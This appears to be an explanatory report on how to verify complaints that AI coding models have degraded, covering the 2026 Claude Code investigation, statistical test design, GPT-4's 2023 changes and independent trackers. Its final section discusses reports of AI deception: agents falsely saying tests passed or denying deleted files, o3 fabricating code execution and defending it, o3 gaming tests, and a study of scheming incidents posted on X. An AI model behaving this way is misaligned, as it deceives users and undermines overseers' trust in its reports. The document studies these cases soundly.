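The complaint included a long analysis of Claude Code's logs, and VibeCodeHQ credits the analysis to Laurenzo. But in the discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, a commenter called noxa wrote, "I'm the author of the report in there." The commenter linked to a script in the GitHub account of Ben Vanik, who works with Laurenzo on the IREE compiler. The same account has a copy of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data".

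Most likely, Laurenzo filed the issue, Vanik supplied the logs and directed the analysis, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the calculations and wrote the text. The logs seem to come from one very heavy user's projects rather than a sample of programmers at AMD, which affects how far the results apply.

#### What the logs showed

The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026. They contain 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as reading a file, changing it or running a command. The analysis includes the number of files Claude read for each edit, because a careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing anything.

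| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible changes of mind, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Vanik had also written a script that made Claude carry on when it stopped work with a phrase such as "should I continue?" or "not caused by my changes". According to the analysis, the script did this 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before then.

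It proposes an explanation based on thinking, the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers or acts. More thinking generally improves the result but takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. In early March, Anthropic began hiding this text from users, but the logs still contained an encrypted signature for each block of thinking. In 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature was closely correlated with the length of the text (0.971), so signature length could be used to estimate how much Claude was thinking even when the text was hidden. The median length of thinking fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February.

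#### Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub on 6 April and copied the reply to Hacker News. He thanked the report's author for the careful work but disputed part of the explanation. He wrote that hiding the thinking changed only what users saw, not how much Claude thought.

Cherny accepted that two other changes could have affected thinking. From 9 February, Opus 4.6 had used adaptive thinking, Anthropic's term for letting the model set how long it thinks about each step. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Cherny explained how users could reverse both changes, then closed the issue as completed.

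Several people replied that they were already using high effort. Cherny asked for examples through Claude Code's bug command, and one user posted the identifiers of five sessions. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) reports that Cherny examined them and wrote that the data pointed to "adaptive thinking under-allocating reasoning on certain turns". Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up details such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. These sessions were already set to high effort, so the original advice would not have helped.

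Cherny changed his explanation within a day because the five identifiers let him look at what the model had done on each turn. The totals in the much larger analysis showed that Claude's behaviour had changed, but did not identify a turn on which something had gone wrong.

#### The changes Anthropic confirmed

On 23 April, Anthropic announced that it had traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The models themselves had not changed, and programmers who connected to them directly were unaffected.

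**Lower default effort (4 March to 7 April).** Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because high effort sometimes made Claude think for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. Users saw a message about the change, but most kept the new default, and many found the results worse. Anthropic now calls the change the wrong trade-off.

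**Lost reasoning (26 March to 10 April).** To save time and money, Anthropic meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug deleted it again on every later turn. Claude still had a record of its actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up subscribers' allowances faster, because its servers could no longer reuse earlier work.

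**A limit on words (16 to 20 April).** Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, in most cases, no more than 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one of those tests, the new line had lowered scores by 3%.

The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company, one by suppressing it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later gave Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the code around it, and the model found the bug, which Opus 4.6 had not found.

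Anthropic said that users had made the fixes possible by sending sessions with the feedback command or posting specific examples that others could reproduce. It also reset every subscriber's usage allowance. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems".

#### How much of the analysis held up

Willison's conclusion is right about the complaints as a whole, but Anthropic's findings explain little of what Vanik's logs showed. The limit on words came two weeks after the logs end, and the lost reasoning could have affected only the last week of the logs. The lower default effort fits the dates better, but noxa reported seeing the problem with effort set to the maximum, and Laurenzo said no combination of effort settings had removed Claude's tendency to take the easiest path.

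Most of the decline in reading also happened before Anthropic changed the default effort. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of 9 February and 2.8 in the following week, more than a fortnight before the change. Adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, fits this timing much better. Cherny had confirmed that it sometimes failed, but Anthropic did not list it among the causes. Agent Hypervisor suggests that the bug that deleted reasoning may have looked from outside like missing reasoning, or that further investigation may have ruled out Cherny's first explanation.

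The analysis also did not compare one model with itself, because its good period began before Opus 4.6 launched and ended just after.

The work had changed too. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. By early March he was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The percentages in the analysis imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and nearly 15,000 between 8 and 23 March. Claude may have read less because it was doing different work, or because Vanik had less time to supervise each session. The January logs might have provided a better baseline, but Claude had deleted most of them.

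The script's count of 173 interventions is weaker evidence than it looks. Vanik wrote the script in response to the behaviour and added each phrase after a particular incident. Unless he ran it on older logs, which the analysis does not mention, the count of zero before 8 March may only mean that the script did not exist yet. The total also does not match the listed categories, which add up to 149, or the daily counts, which add up to 176. Vanik's interruptions are a better measure, because he could interrupt Claude in any period.

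The estimated cost of the work at standard prices rose from $345 in February to $42,121 in March, and news reports repeated these figures widely. According to the analysis, part of the increase came from the larger number of sessions. The busiest day was 7 March, the day before quality reportedly dropped, so bad output cannot have been the main reason for that day's total.

#### Did Anthropic hide or ration Claude's thinking?

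The analysis's own estimates contradict its opening claim that the hiding of Claude's thinking "correlates precisely" with the drop in quality. The estimated median length of Claude's thinking was about 560 characters in the first days of March, when nearly all of it was still visible, and about 600 after Anthropic had hidden all of it. This fits Cherny's statement that only the display had changed. Hiding the text did make it harder for users to see how little Claude was thinking, whatever Anthropic intended.

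On Hacker News, noxa made the more serious accusation that Anthropic was varying Claude's thinking according to the load on its servers and had cut it to about a tenth. The estimated length fell less than that, from 2,200 characters to 600, which is a little over a quarter of the earlier figure. The times of day don't support the accusation either. After 8 March, the median was 589 characters during working hours on the US west coast and 485 in the evening and at night. If Anthropic had been rationing thinking when people were at work, the median should have been lower during working hours.

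The analysis acknowledges this but argues that thinking had started to vary much more from hour to hour. Before 8 March, the highest hourly median was 2.6 times the lowest, and afterwards it was 8.8 times. But the highest median in the later period came from 1 a.m., an hour with only 13 blocks of thinking. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the later ratio is also about 2.6.

Anthropic was short of computing power. It told Nolan that demand had stretched its systems, particularly at peak hours, and two of the three confirmed changes aimed to make Claude Code faster or cheaper to run. This gives the company a motive for rationing, but it is not evidence that it did so. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Outsiders can't tell from the logs whether it rationed computing power, because they do not know when its servers were busiest.

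Some complaints remain unexplained. One person on Hacker News noticed the same shortcuts when using Opus 4.6 through Copilot, another company's coding tool, which the changes to Claude Code would not have affected. InfoQ (2026) reports that users also asked about Claude Code passing some tasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which Anthropic's account does not cover.

Another user, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests and found that on 6 March Claude Code began storing much of its earlier work for five minutes instead of an hour. Agent Hypervisor later attributed this to the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. That is unlikely, because the bug arrived on 26 March and an Anthropic employee had already confirmed that the 6 March change was deliberate. Swanson's finding concerned how quickly users used up their allowances, so it could be correct without explaining any drop in quality.

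Outside measurements were little help. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan's article gives no separate figures for these. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. This difference of one percentage point between two models is not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March.

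### A shorter investigation in May 2026

The closest case since then is much less well documented. On 15 May 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said the team was looking into reports that GPT-5.5 had got worse. By the next morning the team had fixed two faults that could explain a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours, according to AIScroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. Sottiaux also promised to reset users' allowances, which *Why Did Codex Usage Limits Suddenly Reset?* (2026) describes as compensation.

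OpenAI did not say what the two faults were. Its status page had recorded errors and slow responses in Codex on 13 May, but it is unclear whether these were related to the two faults. Users had a working product again much sooner than in the three longer investigations, but they could not find out which of their reports had been right about the cause.

| | Claude, August to September 2025 | Codex, September to October 2025 | Claude Code, March to April 2026 |
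|---|---|---|---|
| **Symptoms** | Worse answers, stray foreign characters, broken code | Worse work, slow tasks, sudden changes of language | Forgetfulness, repetition, careless edits, allowances running out early |
| **First response** | Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from normal variation | OpenAI saw no decline in its own use or main statistics | Anthropic pointed to announced changes and settings |
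| **Causes found** | A routing error, a wrong chip setting and a fault in choosing tokens | Older hardware, repeated compaction and other small faults, plus changes in use | Lower default effort, lost reasoning and a limit on words |
| **Delay** | 43 days from the first bug to the full account | 46 days from the model's launch to the report, and about 100 days to fix the missing variables | 50 days from the first change to the full account |
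| **Users' part** | Detailed reports helped to isolate the bugs and showed that Opus 3 was affected | Submitted sessions exposed several faults, and a user traced the missing variables | Submitted sessions and reproducible examples led to the fixes |
| **Still unexplained** | Whether the fault in choosing tokens affected Sonnet 4 | How much each fault contributed | Why Claude read less in Vanik's projects from mid-February |

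## Measuring whether a model has got worse

In all three investigations, the company's own tests did not show the problem at first. After the first investigation, Anthropic admitted that it had "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations", meaning tests whose scores vary by chance about as much as a real fault would change them. Testers therefore need to decide exactly what to compare, and how many runs the comparison needs, before they run a test.

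### A procedure for testing a report

The tester first turns the complaint into a testable claim. The invented programmer's "useless since Tuesday" might become "since 10 November, the agent has completed fewer of our bug fixes". The tester should also define a completed fix in the claim, so that nobody can change the definition after seeing the results.

The next step is to hold the settings constant, which is difficult. A Japanese analysis, *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, examines whether Anthropic had "nerfed" (weakened) a model. According to the documentation it quotes, a full model name refers to a fixed model for programmers who connect directly, but the servers behind it can change. The Claude website's system prompt sometimes changes, and the short model names in Claude Code can switch to a newer model. The tester should therefore record the full model name, the tool version, the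 effort setting and, if possible, the system prompt.

The first comparison should use the same product that the person who complained was using. The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products, so a test that connected directly to the model would have missed them. If the product performs worse than before, the tester can change one part at a time, for example by running the new model in the old harness.

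The tester then runs a set of old tasks on both versions, alternating between them so that a busy hour on the servers affects both equally. Someone should choose the tasks without looking at how either version did on them. It also helps to run the old version twice to see how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

Whoever scores the results should not know which version produced them. A program that runs tests on code already meets this condition, but a person needs to be given the answers in random order, without version names or other clues.

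Testers then have to split the results by platform and user group. At its worst, the routing error of August 2025 affected 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% on Google's. A tester who used Google's service would have found the model working normally and might have dismissed accurate complaints from Anthropic's direct customers.

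Finally, the tester looks for the date of the change within each group and compares it with the developer's list of updates. Combining the groups can hide this date. Anthropic explained that its three changes in spring 2026 each affected different traffic on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A tester who tries every day of the month as a possible starting date also has 30 chances to mistake a random dip for a real decline. Reversing the suspected update and rerunning the tasks is a much better check.

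### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a model normally succeeds at 60% of tasks, and a fault lowers that to 30% on the requests it affects. (Anthropic did not publish how much its routing error lowered quality.) If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average success rate falls by 0.8% of 30 points, or 0.24 points. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 4.8 points.

The number of runs needed for each version, *n*, is approximately:

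*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates of the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test shows a difference between two equally good versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. The part in square brackets measures how much results vary by chance.

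For a drop from 60% to 57%, the first part is 7.84, the part in square brackets is 0.485, and the squared difference is 0.0009, which gives about 4,200 runs per version.

| What the test compares | Success rates | Difference in points | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 0.8% affected | 60% and 59.76% | 0.24 | 650,000 |
| All requests, 3-point drop | 60% and 57% | 3 | 4,200 |
| All requests, 16% affected | 60% and 55.2% | 4.8 | 1,700 |
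| Affected requests with unaffected ones | 60% and 30% | 30 | 40 |

The 3-point drop is about the size of the one Anthropic eventually found after adding its word limit. The 16% figure applied only to the worst hour, so a tester would have had to do the 1,700 runs within that hour.

Sorting the requests helps so much because unaffected requests dilute the difference, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of the dilution. If a fault affects 1 request in 125, the average drop is 125 times smaller than the drop on the affected requests, so detecting it takes roughly 125², or 16,000, times as many runs. A developer who can send test tasks straight to each group of servers needs about 40 runs per group. One who can only record which server handled each task would need about 5,000 runs to get 40 affected ones, still far fewer than the 1.3 million needed to compare two versions without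 sorting the requests.

Splitting the results into too many groups makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests 20 groups at 5% significance and the model has not got worse in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here gives a threshold of 0.25%. The test of affected requests then needs about 75 runs per group instead of 40.

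The formula also assumes the runs are independent. With sticky routing, 100 runs in one session might all go to the same server and so provide little evidence about the others. Running one task 100 times also provides little evidence about other tasks.

Most users could not afford a test of this size. Marginlab, which tests coding agents every day, estimated that running 50 tasks a day would cost $100 to $150 at standard prices, or $2 to $3 a task. At that rate, 4,200 runs on each of two versions would cost about $17,000 to $25,000. A user who has saved 40 old tasks can reliably detect a drop in success rate from 60% to 30%, but finding no significant difference would not rule out a smaller decline.

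### GPT-4's changing answers in 2023

A larger test can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. By the summer of 2023, many people believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and some suspected that OpenAI had weakened it to save money, which the company denied. In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm the decline. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had kept available to programmers.

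GPT-4 was tested on identifying prime numbers to see whether it had got worse. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The model's usual answer had changed, but both versions were equally bad at the task.

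Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do if someone finds the right prompt, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for the same model. Developers regularly fine-tune the model afterwards, which is cheaper and strongly affects its behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected behaviour to change much more than capability between March and June.

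Chen, Zaharia and Zou later revised the study to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor had found both versions equally bad, but they used different composites, leaving out every number with a factor below 30 to prevent shortcuts. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor, and more than half are even, so the March version could easily reject many of those in the revised study.

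The revised study also traced most of the fall in accuracy to the June version ignoring the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version followed the instruction and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version usually just answered "No" and averaged four. Without the instruction, the gap narrowed to 60% for the March version and 51% for the June version.

This supports the distinction between behaviour and capability, but it doesn't show that the June version could still do the task. To show that, someone would have had to find a prompt that restored the old score. The coding part of the study comes closer. The share of answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, while the March version's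 score stayed at 52%. With only 50 problems, a gain this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so it is weak evidence of improvement. But the June version had clearly not lost the ability to write code.

A user who reported that GPT-4 could no longer write code would have been wrong about its capability, but if their software ran the answers automatically, it would have failed far more often than before. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability, and say it is "little comfort" to hear that a new prompt might bring the old results back. A tester should therefore score answers twice, first as the user received them and then with the formatting corrected. If only the first score has fallen, the problem is the formatting.

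In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, because a result may reflect the wording of the prompt rather than the model. Trying several wordings is a partial check for this.

An average can hide changes in individual answers. In the same study, GPT-4's accuracy on questions from a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so some users would have met new mistakes while others saw old ones disappear. The researchers also ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey to measure how much its answers varied by chance. Its answers differed on 2.8% of questions between the two March runs and 7% between the two June runs, compared with 27% between March and June. Chance could therefore explain only a small part of the change.

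### The complaint that GPT-4 had become lazy

In late 2023, users complained that ChatGPT was giving shorter answers or refusing to finish tasks. Some suggested that the model had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that one developer found answers were 5% shorter when the model was told it was December than when it was told it was May.

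The developer, Rob Lynch, had given the model the same coding task with different dates in its system prompt, and the result spread widely on X. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that Lynch's statistical test was meant for normally distributed data, and the lengths of ChatGPT's answers are not normally distributed. With a more suitable test, Arawjo found no significant difference.

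The objection about the distribution matters less with a large sample, because average lengths are then close to normally distributed even when individual lengths aren't. The failure to replicate the effect is more damaging, though it can't rule out a small effect unless the sample was big enough to detect one.

Even a reliable 5% difference in length would have explained little, because users were complaining about unfinished tasks, and one complete answer can be 5% shorter than another. Lynch's test also compared two dates on one model, so it could not show whether the model had changed since the summer. Rerunning prompts that the model had completed in the summer, on both the old and new versions, would have tested the complaint.

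OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and wrote that the behaviour "certainly isn't intentional" and that it was looking into a fix. James Zou, who co-wrote the July study, told CIO Dive that the laziness was in line with the unintended changes his team had found earlier. So the complaints could have been right even though the most popular explanation had almost no support.

### Finding signals in complaint counts

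A developer with thousands of complaints has to decide which to investigate before testing anything. Drug regulators face the same problem with reports of side effects. They usually don't know what share of patients with a symptom report it, so a raw count is weak evidence of how common the symptom is. Instead, they compare the proportion of reports about one drug that mention the symptom with the proportion for other drugs.

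The same calculation works for versions of a coding tool. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Complaints about forgotten instructions | Other complaints | Total | Share about forgotten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| All other versions | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |

If users of the new version complained about the same things as everyone else, about 4% of their 200 complaints, or 8, would concern forgotten instructions. The developer received 30, or 15%. The ratio of the two shares, which regulators call the proportional reporting ratio, is 15% ÷ 4% = 3.75. A common rule treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate, but the ratio doesn't mean that the new version forgets instructions 3.75 times as often.

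Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a post about forgotten instructions goes viral and 60 more users of the new version report the problem. The share rises to 90 out of 260, or 35%, and the ratio rises to 8.7, although the tool is behaving as before. If the viral post is instead about usage allowances and brings in 400 complaints about them, forgotten instructions make up only 30 of 600 complaints, or 5%. The ratio then falls to 1.25, low enough that the problem could be missed.

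A developer can correct the second distortion more easily than a medicine regulator can, because it knows how many sessions each version handled and can divide the number of reports by that. A rate of 30 reports in 50,000 sessions doesn't change when more people complain about allowances. Dividing by sessions doesn't correct the first distortion, because the post increased the number of reports about forgotten instructions. To correct that, the developer can count only the reports that arrived before the post.

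### What independent trackers have found

Several third parties now test coding models regularly, so a user who suspects a decline can check whether anyone has measured one. In 2025, the tracker IsItNerfed recorded a decline in Claude Code that coincided with the worst period of the routing error, 29 August to 4 September according to Anthropic. Because of the sticky routing, a tracker that reached the wrong servers would have seen a much larger drop than the average user did.

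Marginlab runs 50 tasks a day in Claude Code, taken from SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale Labs describes as a set of 1,865 programming tasks from 41 professional software projects. In January 2026, during an online discussion of Marginlab's results, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that a fault in the harness had lasted from 26 to 28 January. But with 50 tasks and a 60% success rate, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so a two-day fault has to have a very large effect to stand out. One of the creators of SWE-bench, an earlier, similar test, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Based on Marginlab's cost estimate, that would cost at least $3,000 a day.

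*I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, by Brown, also used SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Code's success rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52% in the last week. Codex stayed between 54% and 58% across three models. Brown calls the fall in Claude Code statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the tracker ran 50 tasks a day, as Marginlab does, a single day at 52% would be only about 1.9 standard errors below 65%. Testing at the 5% level every day for 95 days would also produce about five false alarms on average. Several bad days in a row would be stronger evidence. Brown also sells a service for switching between companies' models, and benefits if customers worry about relying on one company.

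Another tracker, described in AI Stupid Level's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), tests for sustained declines with the Page-Hinkley test. The test adds up how far each day's score falls below the running average, after a small allowance for noise, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Ten slightly low days can therefore trigger an alarm even if no single day would. On 8 November 2026 the tracker gave Sonnet 4.6 a score of 88 ± 0.4 out of 100 and reported no sustained decline.

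That margin is narrow, but the coding part of the score comes from only seven tasks, each attempted seven times. The tracker has followed Sonnet 4.6 since February, but it has only 25 to 46 days of results on its current tests, so they can't settle whether the model is worse than it was in spring. The tracker also connects directly to the model, so it would have missed the faults in Claude Code.

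The most informative tracker is LiveNerf, because its creator also published evidence of what it could not detect. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, started with 2,336 questions and found that Opus 5.5 got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong. Such questions are of little use for detecting a small decline, so LiveNerf mainly uses 78 questions that the model sometimes got right. Opus 5.5 scored 58.4% on LiveNerf in the first ten days of testing, which began about two and a half days after the model's launch, then 59.2% in the next ten days and 57.1% in the ten after that.

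NinjaHawk estimates that the score fell by 1.5 points from the first period to the last, slightly more than the gap between the two published scores, with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5 points to a gain of 2. NinjaHawk also estimates that LiveNerf can reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more in ten days. LiveNerf found no decline, but it would probably have missed a drop the size of the 3-point one that Anthropic found in 2026.

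NinjaHawk also weakened the model on purpose to see whether the test would notice:

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy, with standard error | Change in length of output |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort instead of high | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low effort instead of high | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

None of the three changes in accuracy is significant at the 5% level, so in these trials the test could not reliably detect that NinjaHawk had substituted an older model. Output length changed much more clearly. If a developer quietly reduced effort, a tracker might detect shorter output well before it could confirm a fall in accuracy.

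The answer key has problems too. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions and found eight answers that looked wrong and about 30 questions that were ambiguous. Choosing questions that the model sometimes missed probably let in more of these, because a model will often appear to miss a question with a bad answer key. NinjaHawk kept the questions because changing them halfway through would have made the periods impossible to compare.

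Trackers that count passed tests can also miss changes that programmers care about. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared automated scores with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts. The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the automated pass rate, after adjusting for how often they accepted the original human solutions. An update that made a model's code messier but still correct could therefore annoy users without lowering a tracker's score.

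LiveNerf also runs a fixed version of Claude Code with fixed settings. This makes it easier to attribute a change to the model or its servers, but LiveNerf won't detect a bug in a new release of Claude Code or a change to the default effort. To catch those as well, a tracker would have to run the same questions on the newest release with its default settings.

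## Checking reports that a model deceived its user

A user might report that a coding agent deleted a folder and then said it had deleted nothing. Such an event matters even if it never happens again. Repeated tests can show whether a model's average performance has fallen, but they are less help here because one event would hardly change the average. Whoever checks the report has to work from a single case, and often only from what the user happened to save.

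People also disagree about what such a case means. The invented programmer's agent said that all the tests had passed. A log can show whether the tests ran and whether the agent saw any sign that they hadn't, but it can rarely show why the agent made the false statement. The agent may have lost track of its work, filled a gap with a likely-sounding sentence, or covered up a failure so that the user would accept the result. The bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in spring 2026 could easily have caused it to give false accounts without any goal. All of these would count as deception, but only the cover-up is close to scheming.

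Role-play and forgery can look the same in a screenshot. The user may have asked the model to play a dishonest robot and left out that request, or may have invented the whole exchange.

### A ladder of evidence

Evidence of deception gets stronger in roughly five steps:

| Evidence | What it can establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Anecdote | Someone believes that a model misled them | Whether it happened at all |
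| Screenshot | What a screen appeared to show | Forgery, cropping, role-play, or instructions outside the picture |
| Full log | What the user asked, what the agent did and what it then told the user | Why it happened, and whether it would happen again |
| Reproduction | The behaviour recurs under the same conditions | Which of those conditions matters |
| Controlled test | How often it happens, and what makes it more or less frequent | Whether ordinary use resembles the test |

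People can act on a report before it reaches the bottom row. If a full log shows an agent deleting files it was told to keep, that is reason enough to remove its permission to delete, whatever caused the behaviour.

#### Forged and misread transcripts

Screenshots are easy to forge, since anyone can change the words on a web page before taking a picture. A link made with a chatbot's own sharing function is better evidence. In *Scheming in the wild*, a study of users' posts on X, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) regard such links as impossible to doctor. But a link may not show standing instructions the user gave the model beforehand. Links also cover only chats, so most evidence about agents that work in a terminal still comes as screenshots.

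Even an authentic screenshot can mislead. Claude's users see a summary of its reasoning written by a second model. One screenshot in the study appears to show this second model refusing to summarise a passage because it contained disguised text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues present this as potential evidence that Claude was trying to deceive the summariser, though they could not verify the screenshot. Garbled output, or text Claude copied from the user's prompt, might have caused the same refusal. Telling these explanations apart would require the original prompt and reasoning.

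The reasoning a model writes before it answers is imperfect evidence, because it does not always reflect what produced the answer. A line in the reasoning about concealing something from the user is therefore weaker evidence than an act of concealment.

Many users post a model's confession as proof. In one of the study's cases, an agent had recommended a design that kept the agent itself at the centre of the system. When the user challenged it, the agent called this a "control bias". But a model may agree with an accusation simply because the user made it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces a method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts, which OpenAI applied to a version of GPT-5. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, that model admitted a real hallucination in 39.2% of cases across five evaluations,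 and admitted one that had not happened in another 11%. About 22% of its confessions were false despite this training, so a confession from an ordinary chatbot to an angry user deserves even less trust.

#### Logs, replays and controlled tests

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing ways of reporting incidents are not sufficient for understanding them, and that structured information such as users' prompts would help explain their causes. With a full log, an investigator can compare, in chronological order, what the user asked for or forbade, what each command returned, and what the agent said about it.

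Suppose the invoice agent's log shows that the tests failed and that the agent's next message said they had passed. Confusion is a poor explanation, because the agent had just received the failing result. Confusion is much more likely if 200 messages and two summaries of the conversation came between the test result and the agent's claim.

To reproduce the behaviour, the investigator restores the files and the conversation to the moment before the false statement and lets the agent continue, repeating this perhaps 50 times. If the false statement doesn't recur in 50 runs, the agent probably makes it less than 6% of the time under those conditions. The user's report may still be accurate, since a log of the original event still records what happened.

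A controlled test changes one condition at a time. In half the runs, the tester could tell the agent that a colleague will rerun the tests. In the other half, the tester should ask the agent to be careful without mentioning a check, because any reminder might make it more careful. If the agent is just confused, mentioning the check should make little difference. If it makes false statements much rarer, they seem to depend on the chance of someone finding out.

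### Testers and users on o3 in 2025

An early set of reports about o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, went through most of these steps. Newer models have long since replaced o3, so the reports provide little evidence about current models.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a version of o3 before its release. Its testers noticed that o3 claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so, and defended the claim when questioned. Transluce then set up an automated investigator, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to hold many similar conversations, and used automated classifiers to count the false claims. Its report, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT models did.

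The comparison started from a few strange conversations and measured a difference between families of models. It did not establish that o3 meant to deceive anyone. One explanation Transluce suggested was that o3 could not see its reasoning from earlier turns, so when asked how it had reached an answer, it produced a plausible story.

Heavy users soon encountered similar behaviour. In *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who wrote that o3 "tries to sneak fabricated info into my email drafts". Transluce's results make the fabrication easy to believe, but "sneak" implies intent, which neither Wildeford nor Transluce could check. According to The Decoder, METR tested o3 for three weeks before its release and found it gaming the tests in about 1–2% of cases. Gaming a test is a related fault, but a model can do it without saying anything false.

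### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's study of posts on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, wanted evidence of scheming from ordinary use. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and some experiments are set up in ways that make bad behaviour likely.

The researchers collected posts published on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post had to mention AI, contain a word that suggested scheming or alarm, and include an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, removed clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the rest, including the text in images, and scored each post from 0 to 9. Finally, they grouped posts about the same event.

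| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Unique incidents | 698 | 78% |

#### What the scores mean

The score mainly measures how strong the evidence is. Irrelevant posts and plain errors get 0 or 1, and a claim without evidence gets 2. Posts that score 3 or 4 include some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. A 5 requires a clear transcript or screenshot, and a "scheming-related" explanation must be more plausible than an innocent one. A 6 requires strong evidence of behaviour that was limited in scope, and a post that scores 7 should worry a sceptical expert. An 8 is for more severe or more strategic behaviour, and a 9 is for a serious case that is verifiable, strategic, covert and beyond reasonable doubt.

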